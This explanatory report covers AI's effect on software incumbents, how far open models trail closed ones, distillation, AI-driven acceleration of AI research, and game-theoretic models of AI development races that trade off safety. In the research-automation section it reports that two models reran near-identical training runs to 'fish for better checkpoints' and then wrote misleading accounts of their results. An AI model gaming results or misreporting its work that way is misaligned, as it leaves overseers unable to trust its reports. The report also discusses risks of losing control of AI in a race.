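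Software companies are changing how they charge, but few have abandoned per-seat fees. Gupta (2026), in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, examined public price lists up to September 2026 and found that established companies mostly add usage charges to those fees. GitHub did this in 2025 for its coding assistant, Copilot, and Notion now sells AI credits alongside its seats. Charging for results is rare outside customer service, where it is easy to agree on whether the software has solved a customer's problem. Zendesk already charges for each problem its own AI resolves, although it supposedly can't copy its AI challengers without harming its per-agent fees. It added the new charge while keeping the per-agent fees, so it may still have to decide whether to sacrifice them.

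Many software companies haven't worked out how to charge for AI. In a 2025 survey cited by Candy and Harrison, 70% of software companies had launched AI features, but only 41% of those companies were formally charging for them.

Salesforce is also buying its challengers. In 2026 it paid $3.6 billion for Fin, whose AI customer-service agent costs $0.99 per resolved conversation, and agreed to pay $2.7 billion for Cresta, which also automates customer service. An incumbent that can afford such acquisitions may keep its position even if its original product declines.

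### How cheap code has become

The claim that AI has made code cheap to write is well supported. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code in 11 days. Anthropic, which makes Claude, owns Bun, so it had a reason to publicise the result.

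GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code, and one engineer did most of the work with support from a team. That engineer said the AI cost about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

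Both were rewrites, though, and a rewrite is easier than a new product. The engineers could run the old and new programs side by side and compare their behavior. Someone trying to copy Salesforce can see its screens but not its code, and has to discover how it handles thousands of unusual cases.

In autumn 2026, the developers of a project called the Craft suite set out to recreate 12 well-known programs, including Photoshop, Word and Excel. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) found in *The Customer Is the Builder* that the project produced more than 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public work. The project's own plans listed nine of the programs as alpha versions and three as even earlier, and rated the median program as 50% ready for real work, which may be surprisingly high after only 12 days.

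### Why a copy of the code isn't a copy of the business

To stop buying a software product, customers only need to recreate the parts they use. Writing the code is one of several costs of doing so. Malo and colleagues argue that a customer will build its own tool when the full cost of building and running it is lower than the full cost of buying.

A hypothetical company spends $190,000 over three years on a subscription, including setup. The table uses invented numbers to show what an in-house replacement might cost.

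| Cost over three years | Expensive code | Cheap code | Cheap code and cheap upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the program | $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Checking that it works | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Moving data and staff to it | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Hosting and maintenance | $120,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Expected cost of failures | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $290,000 | $195,000 | $135,000 |

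In this example, the cost of writing the program falls by 95%, but the company should still keep its subscription. It should switch only if AI also makes maintenance cheaper. The future of many software companies depends on whether that happens, and there is much less evidence about AI's effect on maintenance costs than about its effect on the cost of writing software. A supplier also spreads its maintenance costs over thousands of customers and can use the same AI agents to do the work.

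So far, purchasing has changed much less than programming. In the US national accounts, purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% of software investment in 2022 to 49.6% in 2025, while software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. Malo and colleagues point out that this measure values home-made software by what companies pay their developers, so it misses any increase in what the same developers produce. In a McKinsey survey in May and June 2026, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the tool with coding agents, though nobody knows how much those purchases were worth.

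Cheaper software could help the industry. The Economist's *Why software stocks like Salesforce, Workday, SAP and ServiceNow are getting pummelled* found that when software prices in America fell by 10%, spending on software rose by 20%, as companies found more uses for it. But incumbents would benefit only if they kept enough of the larger market.

### Chegg: the product became free

Chegg sold students a monthly subscription to worked answers to textbook questions. On May 2, 2023, its shares fell 48% after its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said ChatGPT was slowing the growth in new customers. Chegg's revenue fell from $767 million in 2022 to $618 million in 2024. In the third quarter of 2025 it was $78 million, 43% less than a year earlier, and that October Chegg announced that it would cut 45% of its staff.

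AI wasn't Chegg's only problem. Its shares had already halved in November 2021, when students were returning to classrooms and fewer people were enrolling in college. But a demand slump after the pandemic doesn't explain why the decline sped up in 2025.

Chegg's shares collapsed even though it had announced a study assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 two weeks earlier, in April 2023. The assistant couldn't save the company because its main asset was a huge library of answers, and a chatbot could produce new ones for free. Few business software companies are in such a weak position, because an error usually harms their customers more than a wrong answer harms a student, and those customers can't leave at the end of the month without moving their records.

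### Stack Overflow: the users left and the archive stayed

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions. New questions fell from 207,000 in March 2014, its busiest month, to 986 in September 2026, which is 99.1% below the 2022 level, according to Malo and colleagues. The decline began years before ChatGPT, but they cite research by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues that found a further drop relative to similar forums after ChatGPT's release.

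Stack Overflow, which the investment group Prosus bought for $1.8 billion in 2021, still has products that people will pay for. Its old answers were still valuable, partly to the companies whose products had drawn its users away, and it agreed to supply its data to Google in February 2024 and to OpenAI in May 2024. It also sells a private version of its software that companies use to store their own technical knowledge.

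The archive protects Stack Overflow from competitors less than it appears to, however. Users wrote the answers under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit, so Stack Overflow is mainly selling convenient and properly authorised access. The archive is also ageing. With fewer than a thousand new questions a month, the site will have little to offer on future programming tools.

### Google: the threatened incumbent caught up

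When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Google looked like a classic target for disruption. It made most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly left less room for them. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but OpenAI turned it into a hit product first. On February 8, 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value after an advertisement for its chatbot Bard contained a factual mistake.

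The fear returned on May 7, 2025, when an Apple executive testified that searches in its Safari browser had fallen for the first time. Alphabet's shares dropped by more than 7% that day. But its search revenue kept growing, rising 60% from $39.5 billion in the third quarter of 2022, just before ChatGPT, to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Google's Gemini models now compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic.

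Unlike Chegg, Google had its own researchers, chips and data centres, a profitable business to pay for them, and billions of existing users. It was also willing to put AI answers above its search results, despite the risk to its advertising. Its recovery is strong evidence that an incumbent can survive a technology that seems designed to replace it, though few incumbents have comparable resources.

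Some of the damage fell on other companies instead. In February 2025, Chegg sued Google, claiming that the AI answers in its search results kept students from visiting Chegg's site. Chegg said its traffic from non-subscribers was 49% lower in January than a year earlier. It had already lost customers to OpenAI, a new rival, before it began losing visitors to Google, an incumbent that had adopted the same technology.

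## How long an AI developer's lead lasts

The argument that cheap AI ruins software companies also applies to AI developers. A frontier developer spends heavily to build a model, and its rivals soon offer a similar one for less.

The idea that rivals can soon copy an AI developer's advances became famous in 2023, when an internal Google memo leaked under the title "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) describe the memo's warning that open models had been "quietly eating our lunch" while the companies with closed models competed with each other. If anyone could soon copy a new capability, developers could no longer charge much for their models and would have to look for an advantage elsewhere in the industry.

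The memo forecast the technology well. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the best closed ones, and the price of any given level of capability has fallen sharply. Developers have also moved into applications, as the memo's reasoning implied they would. But most customers still buy closed models, which cost several times as much as open ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, which by the memo's argument should have no moat, together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

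### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks, into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points, since the start of 2023. For January to May 2026, it put the average gap at four months and 8 points, which is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

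To measure how far open models lag, Epoch finds the best open model available by each day. It then finds the last date on which the best model in the world wasn't clearly better than that open model. The time between the two dates is that day's lag, and Epoch averages the lags over the whole period.

The estimated lag depends a lot on what "clearly better" means. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculates the index many times, each time from a random sample of the scores, and counts the open model as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows from four months to six.

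Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 153.5. Going by the scores alone, closed models had passed Kimi's level about five months before its release. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, nearly 8 points higher than Kimi.

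According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap equals almost seven months of progress, so the lag is probably closer to the stricter estimate of six months than to the headline figure of four.

Open models are further behind in some skills. In August 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best ones were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in the same field that October, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, the lag was about seven months.

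The measured gap also depends on whether a benchmark is public or private. In 2026, open models were roughly eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, against four to six months on public ones. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so developers can tune their models to do well on it, and some of the questions may end up in the training data by accident. A little of the difference may also come from the companies that host open models for testers, since a badly configured server can make a model perform worse than it should.

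Epoch AI gives weak performance on private benchmarks as one reason its own estimate may be too low. Unreleased models are another reason. Epoch can rank only models with enough public scores, and leading developers sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons, as Anthropic did in April 2026. If a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May, four months of its lead won't appear in the public record. Developers of open models can also hold models back, but they have less to gain because they don't charge for access to the weights.

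All these figures measure how old a capability was when open models reached it. A developer wants to know how long its newest model will stay ahead. The two lengths of time will be the same only if both sides keep improving at the same speed.

### Copying by distillation

A lead is short partly because rivals can distil any model they can buy access to. They collect the stronger model's answers, keep only the ones that work, and train their own model on them. This lets them skip much of the trial and error through which the stronger model learned to solve the same problems.

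Developers that follow the leader can also train comparable models with much less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-5, though it labels that figure speculative. It estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about one eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150.0. Distillation is one possible explanation for the difference, and another is that training methods improve everywhere over time.

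American officials accuse Chinese developers of relying heavily on distillation. In September 2026, three US security agencies said six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, were distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended it in July as standard practice.

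The dispute is mostly about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers close the gap with American ones. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one unnamed American official described distillation as Washington's main explanation for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All of these sources have an interest in the answer. The length of the lag can't settle the dispute, because a company could end up a few months behind either by copying or by doing good research of its own.

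If the American official is right, a frontier developer could lengthen its lead by selling its best model to fewer customers, or to none, but it would lose revenue that it needs to train the next model. If Chinese developers instead depend mostly on their own research, the frontier developer would still lose that revenue but gain very little time. In either case, a company can't distil a model that it can't use, so distillation is much better for catching up than for taking the lead.

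### Prices fall and customers stay

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of state-of-the-art 2023 capability had fallen about a thousandfold by December 2025. Their price records start in July 2023, so the price halved about ten times in 29 months, or roughly once every three months.

The average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models. Closed developers rarely cut a model's price after launch, and they often sell its successor for about the same amount. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations and open models in 10.5%. Closed developers therefore compete mostly by releasing better models at the same price. This lets a developer keep its prices up, but only if it keeps spending on new models.

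Hosting open models looks much more like a commodity business. The number of companies offering to run models through OpenRouter, the marketplace that supplied most of the study's data, rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025. More than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. By then, 75 developers had released open models on the site, while the number with closed models had stayed at ten since April.

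The lead among closed developers changes quickly. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led Demirer and colleagues' intelligence ranking for about a year. Since April 2024, the lead has changed more often and usually by smaller margins. Usage rankings are just as unstable. The model with the largest share of tokens on OpenRouter typically kept its position for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models at the end of the study had accounted for only 20% of use four months earlier, and none had existed ten months earlier.

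Customers have mostly stayed with closed models, even though open ones are cheaper and the closed models' leads are short. Nagle and Yue, who also used OpenRouter data, found that closed models accounted for 80% of tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones, and brought in more than 95% of the money. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the open models' share rose until August 2025 and then fell, and it never stayed above 30% for long.

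Nagle and Yue also looked for customers who seemed to be making a mistake by choosing a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. If all these customers had switched, the average price would have fallen by more than 70%. Scaled up to the whole market, the savings come to $24.8 billion in 2025, and other methods give estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

Those totals are rough, because OpenRouter handles less than 1% of the market. They also depend on benchmarks to rank the models. If open models are eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones, some customers who seemed to be wasting money had probably noticed a difference that didn't show up in the public scores.

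### Why most customers still choose closed models

Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, brand loyalty, poor information and distrust of foreign models as possible explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them. Other details in the two studies make some of these explanations more plausible than others.

The work of rewriting software can't explain much of why customers stay with closed models. OpenRouter gives its customers one standard way to call hundreds of models, so they can try another one with very little programming. Switching should be easiest for these customers, yet they still mostly buy closed models. The remaining explanation is the time it takes to check a new model's work. According to Demirer and colleagues, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those companies still gave over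 90% of their work to a single model.

Quality matters most when mistakes are expensive. Suppose a programming job costs $1 with a closed model and 10 cents with an open one, and each failure costs $50 of an engineer's time. The open model saves 90 cents per job, so it is the better choice only if its failure rate is less than 1.8 percentage points higher. When a mistake costs almost nothing, the cheaper model is clearly the better choice.

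On OpenRouter, programming makes up nearly half of all use and depends on models close to the frontier, while people use much less intelligent models for role-play and translation. So open models have the low-end foothold Christensen describes, but the most valuable customers hadn't started switching to them when the data ended in 2025. They could still switch if cheap models become good enough for most programming.

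Customers' trust in a model is harder to measure than its performance. Many of the best open models come from China, and a bank or a hospital may refuse to use them however well they score on benchmarks, even if they run on servers in its own country. Customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can also take problems to the developer, which has a reputation to protect, while a company that downloads a model has to fix problems itself or rely on its hosting provider.

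Customers also seem to be more loyal to a developer than to a model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude Sonnet, most of its users switched from older versions of Sonnet, and other developers' models lost few users. So a developer can lose its technical lead for a few months and keep many of its customers, if it catches up before they finish testing the alternatives. This loyalty is an advantage, but it is weaker than a moat because it lasts only if the developer keeps up with the frontier.

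### Why a lead might grow

Everything so far assumes that the leader and its followers improve at similar speeds. Recursive self-improvement would make that assumption false. AISI's *Technical primer* uses the term in its strictest sense, to mean AI research that needs no human help. AI companies are some way from that point, but partly automated research could already help the leader improve faster.

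If one developer leads another by 7 ECI points and both improve by 14 points a year, the rival is six months behind. If both double their speed, the rival can cover the same 7 points in three months. If only the leader doubles its speed, the gap grows to 21 points after a year, which would take the rival 18 months to cover. Faster AI research therefore shortens a lead if all developers benefit equally, but lengthens it if only the leader benefits.

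The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

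The public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration started in late 2025.

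When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. The difference could mean that Anthropic is increasing its lead over its rivals, but METR offers two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This explanation is a small piece of evidence about leads, because Anthropic evidently believes that its rivals don't know some of its methods and would benefit from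 learning them.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump in early 2026 and otherwise normal progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included. The result also surprised some specialists, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

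Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts the company's judgement that its mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

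### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the speed of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the Anthropic assessment.

Capabilities improve because developers use more computing power and because they find methods that do more with the same computing power. Suppose each source used to add 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. To double the total to 4 while computing power still adds 1, methods have to add 3, so they must improve three times as fast as before. If methods used to supply two thirds of the progress, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for more uncertainty and uses a range of two to three times.

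Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two are equally important,

research output = √(labour × experimental computing)

If the computing power available for experiments stays the same, doubling output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's final guess is that Anthropic's researchers now work about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

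The result depends heavily on the starting number. If Anthropic is improving only 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's range, and computing power and methods previously contributed equally, methods need to improve 1.6 times as fast and labour needs to rise by a factor of about 2.6. That would still be impressive, but it is well below a factor of ten. The staff's own estimate isn't strong support either, because people often misjudge how much time a tool has saved them.

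### Whether AI can do the research itself

Speeding up researchers is different from replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether a model could invent something from start to finish. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The benchmark for success was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

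On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. But its technique slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for that. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by luck, and then wrote misleading accounts of their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as a way "to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

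Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither matched its results. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 tried to build it and gave up after several bad results. These models seem to have trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

This is only one task, and Owen and Bye expect later models to do better. The result is also more consistent with METR's findings than it seems. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". An assistant can write code, run experiments and fix broken equipment ten times as fast as a person and still be poor at choosing what to try. As long as that is true, people have to check the work, and a company with better AI gets faster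 but is still limited by its staff.

### What it takes for a lead to compound

A lead can reinforce itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than it makes the next improvement harder. Suppose that doubling a model's capability triples the rate of research but makes the next doubling twice as hard. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 8 and the third a little over 5, and however many doublings follow, the total stays under 36 months. If the rate of research only doubles while the difficulty triples, the doublings take 12, 18 and then 27 months, so progress slows down even though AI is still speeding up research.

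Nobody has published a reliable measurement of these two numbers at a frontier developer. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly METR looked or what it considered.

One possible bottleneck is work that has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an argument by Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, that standard growth models wrongly assume companies can divide research among any number of AI researchers. Real projects also need people or machines to coordinate the pieces and put them back together. Thirty two-month training runs still take two months even if they all run at once, and researchers may need the result of one before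 they can design the next. Trammell thinks limits like these could delay or prevent runaway progress. Cotra's estimate partly avoids the objection because it describes researchers who work ten times as fast, not ten times as many researchers, but faster thinking doesn't shorten the experiments they have to wait for.

Even runaway progress would favour the leader only if it could keep the benefits to itself. If Anthropic sells the same model that its own researchers use, other companies' engineers can use it too, even if the terms of service forbid it. The leader does better if it uses its strongest models internally for months before selling them, and if its new training methods stay secret. It also needs enough chips to test the extra ideas and train on the results. A rival with more chips and slightly worse AI might move just as fast.

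The lead must also last until the feedback becomes strong. In the example above, the leader's second doubling starts after 12 months. A rival that catches up within six months could start its own at about the same time. Since closed developers are often closer to each other than to the best open models, the current leader can't count on being the one that benefits.

Some informed people expect full automation to take much longer. The AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 in a debate on November 27, 2026, three weeks after METR published its assessment. He saw about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, according to Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. A date like 2040 is easier to believe given the Epoch experiment, Trammell's argument and the uncertainty in METR's figures, which allow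 for a speed-up of only 1.3 times.

If Erdil's median is right, an advantage that a developer has in 2026 is unlikely to decide who is ahead when AI can do all the research. Developers would gain and lose leads of six or even ten months many times before then, as each new generation of models came out. But even on Erdil's estimate, there is a one-in-five chance that the explosion comes within about two years, and a company that is six months ahead at that point might keep its lead permanently.

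## What turns competition into a race at the expense of safety

The hope of a permanent lead, or the fear that a rival will get one, could turn ordinary competition between AI developers into a race.

In an ordinary market, a company's reward depends on how many customers it wins and keeps, so a café slightly worse than its rivals can do good business for decades. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines a technological race as a competition in which the largest reward goes to the first company to develop the technology. *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) models the extreme case, in which the winner takes the whole reward and every team pays for its research whether or not it wins.

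### Patent races and arms races

A patent race ends when the law gives the winner exclusive rights to the invention for a fixed time. AI developers usually have neither an end point nor that protection. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept the methods secret, but DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that o1's release was itself valuable to rivals because it showed that the approach worked. Askell and colleagues think AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies keep competing to stay ahead. Companies still benefit from moving fast in such a race, especially when rivals are close behind.

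An arms race between states is more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in a race between the United States and China: a country might fall behind its rival, the race might start a war, and people might lose control of the AI. War is a danger partly because a state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may strike first.

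Companies face the first and third of these dangers, but they don't have to fear a military attack from a rival. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) accordingly discusses the military and corporate races separately. The term "arms race" still describes how companies provoke each other. One developer spends more because its rival did, the rival responds, and neither ends up further ahead.

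The comparison to an arms race is misleading in other ways. AI developers sell their models to almost anyone, whereas states don't sell their best missiles to their enemies. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented more than 16 million exchanges, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in distillation campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. AI developers also have customers, so they would keep building models even without a rival. And while one side can win a normal arms race, the researcher Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case a developer can lose by rushing.

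Talking about a race can be harmful too. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) consider the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cutting corners on safety. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their work, warns that people who think they are in a race start to see ethical considerations as "impediments" and talk less to rival groups. Arbel and Tokson add that the race gives companies "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

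Some companies benefit from talk of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Marc Andreessen, a founder of a16z, used the idea in an essay opposing AI safety regulation. But it is hard to know how much the talk itself changes what developers do, because some of it is accurate. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the talk reflects real changes in strategy, such as companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers.

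### Two games with different remedies

Two simple games show why the kind of race matters. Suppose companies A and B can each race or slow down, where slowing down means doing proper safety work even if it delays a release. They can still compete on everything else. The numbers in each cell are invented, with A's payoff first and B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
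| A slows down | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If developer B slows down, developer A gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 6 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by slowing down. So A should race whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both end up with 2, when they could each have had 6 if both had slowed down.

Now suppose both companies believe that racing carries a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves the racer with nothing. This halves the expected value of racing.

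| Stag hunt | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still prefers to race if B races, but now prefers to slow down if B slows down. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but may each be tempted to chase a hare alone.

In a stag hunt, A's decision depends on how much it trusts B. If A thinks B will slow down with probability p, slowing down is better when:

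6p > 4p + 1(1 − p)

That is true whenever p is above one third, and an inspection or a believable promise could be enough to raise it that high. In the prisoner's dilemma, slowing down earns 6p and racing earns 8p + 2(1 − p), or 6p + 2, so racing is always better by 2, even if A is certain that B will slow down.

Reassurance therefore can't solve a prisoner's dilemma by itself. The payoffs have to change, for example through a fine for racing, legal liability or an agreement to share the prize. In this example, any penalty above 2 would be enough. Askell and colleagues point out that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

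Racing is less attractive to companies that expect to compete again, because a rival may retaliate later. This can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something more like a stag hunt, in which each company prefers to hold back if the others do too. But if AI progress becomes so fast that one round settles everything, rivals will have no chance to retaliate.

The two tables differ only in how dangerous the companies think racing is, so the companies may disagree about which game they are playing. If A sees a 50% risk of disaster and B sees none, B will race. A knows this, so it will race too, and get 1 instead of nothing. The less worried company effectively decides for both. Talk of a race can also lead companies to race in a stag hunt. If it persuades A that B will probably race, A's estimate of p may fall below one third, and A will then race even though nothing else has changed.

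### How much safety can the leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how companies choose how careful to be when building AI. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the AI first. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

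In the model, a team that builds a successful AI gets 1, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If a rival builds a successful AI, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is their "enmity", meaning how much they mind losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to companies and explains that a company with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity doesn't have to involve dislike. It is high if losing means bankruptcy and low if a company can still make a decent living in second place.

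Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up has two options:

- It can stay behind and get (1 − e)s.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it just under s − Δ.

Overtaking is worthwhile if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. If Δ/e is more than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

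With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The runner-up would get 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by staying behind and slightly less than 0.3 by overtaking, so it stays behind. With an enmity of 0.3 or lower, the leader takes every precaution.

This result means that weak moats don't necessarily make a race safer. If companies can copy each other's models within months, a company loses less by coming second, so enmity falls, but leads also shrink. If the lead and enmity both halve, Δ/e stays the same and the leader is no more careful than before.

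Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, a promise by companies to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner would donate half its prize, and each company regards the money going to good causes as 40% as bad as a disaster, an enmity of 1 effectively falls to 0.625. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety then rises from 0.3 to 0.48. The companies would still have to trust the winner to pay.

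### When knowing more makes things worse

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about each other's capabilities. They compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, where a high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners on safety.

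A team that knows nothing weighs small changes in its safety. Cutting safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss are equal when:

s = µ/(en)

Teams settle at that level, or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for two teams in each situation, using the paper's formulas.

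| | Know nothing | Know own capability | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, the risk of disaster is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, so disaster becomes likely only when all the teams are weak. When every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from a close contest, however capable the teams are. As the table shows, if teams already know their own capabilities, making them public can raise or lower the risk of disaster.

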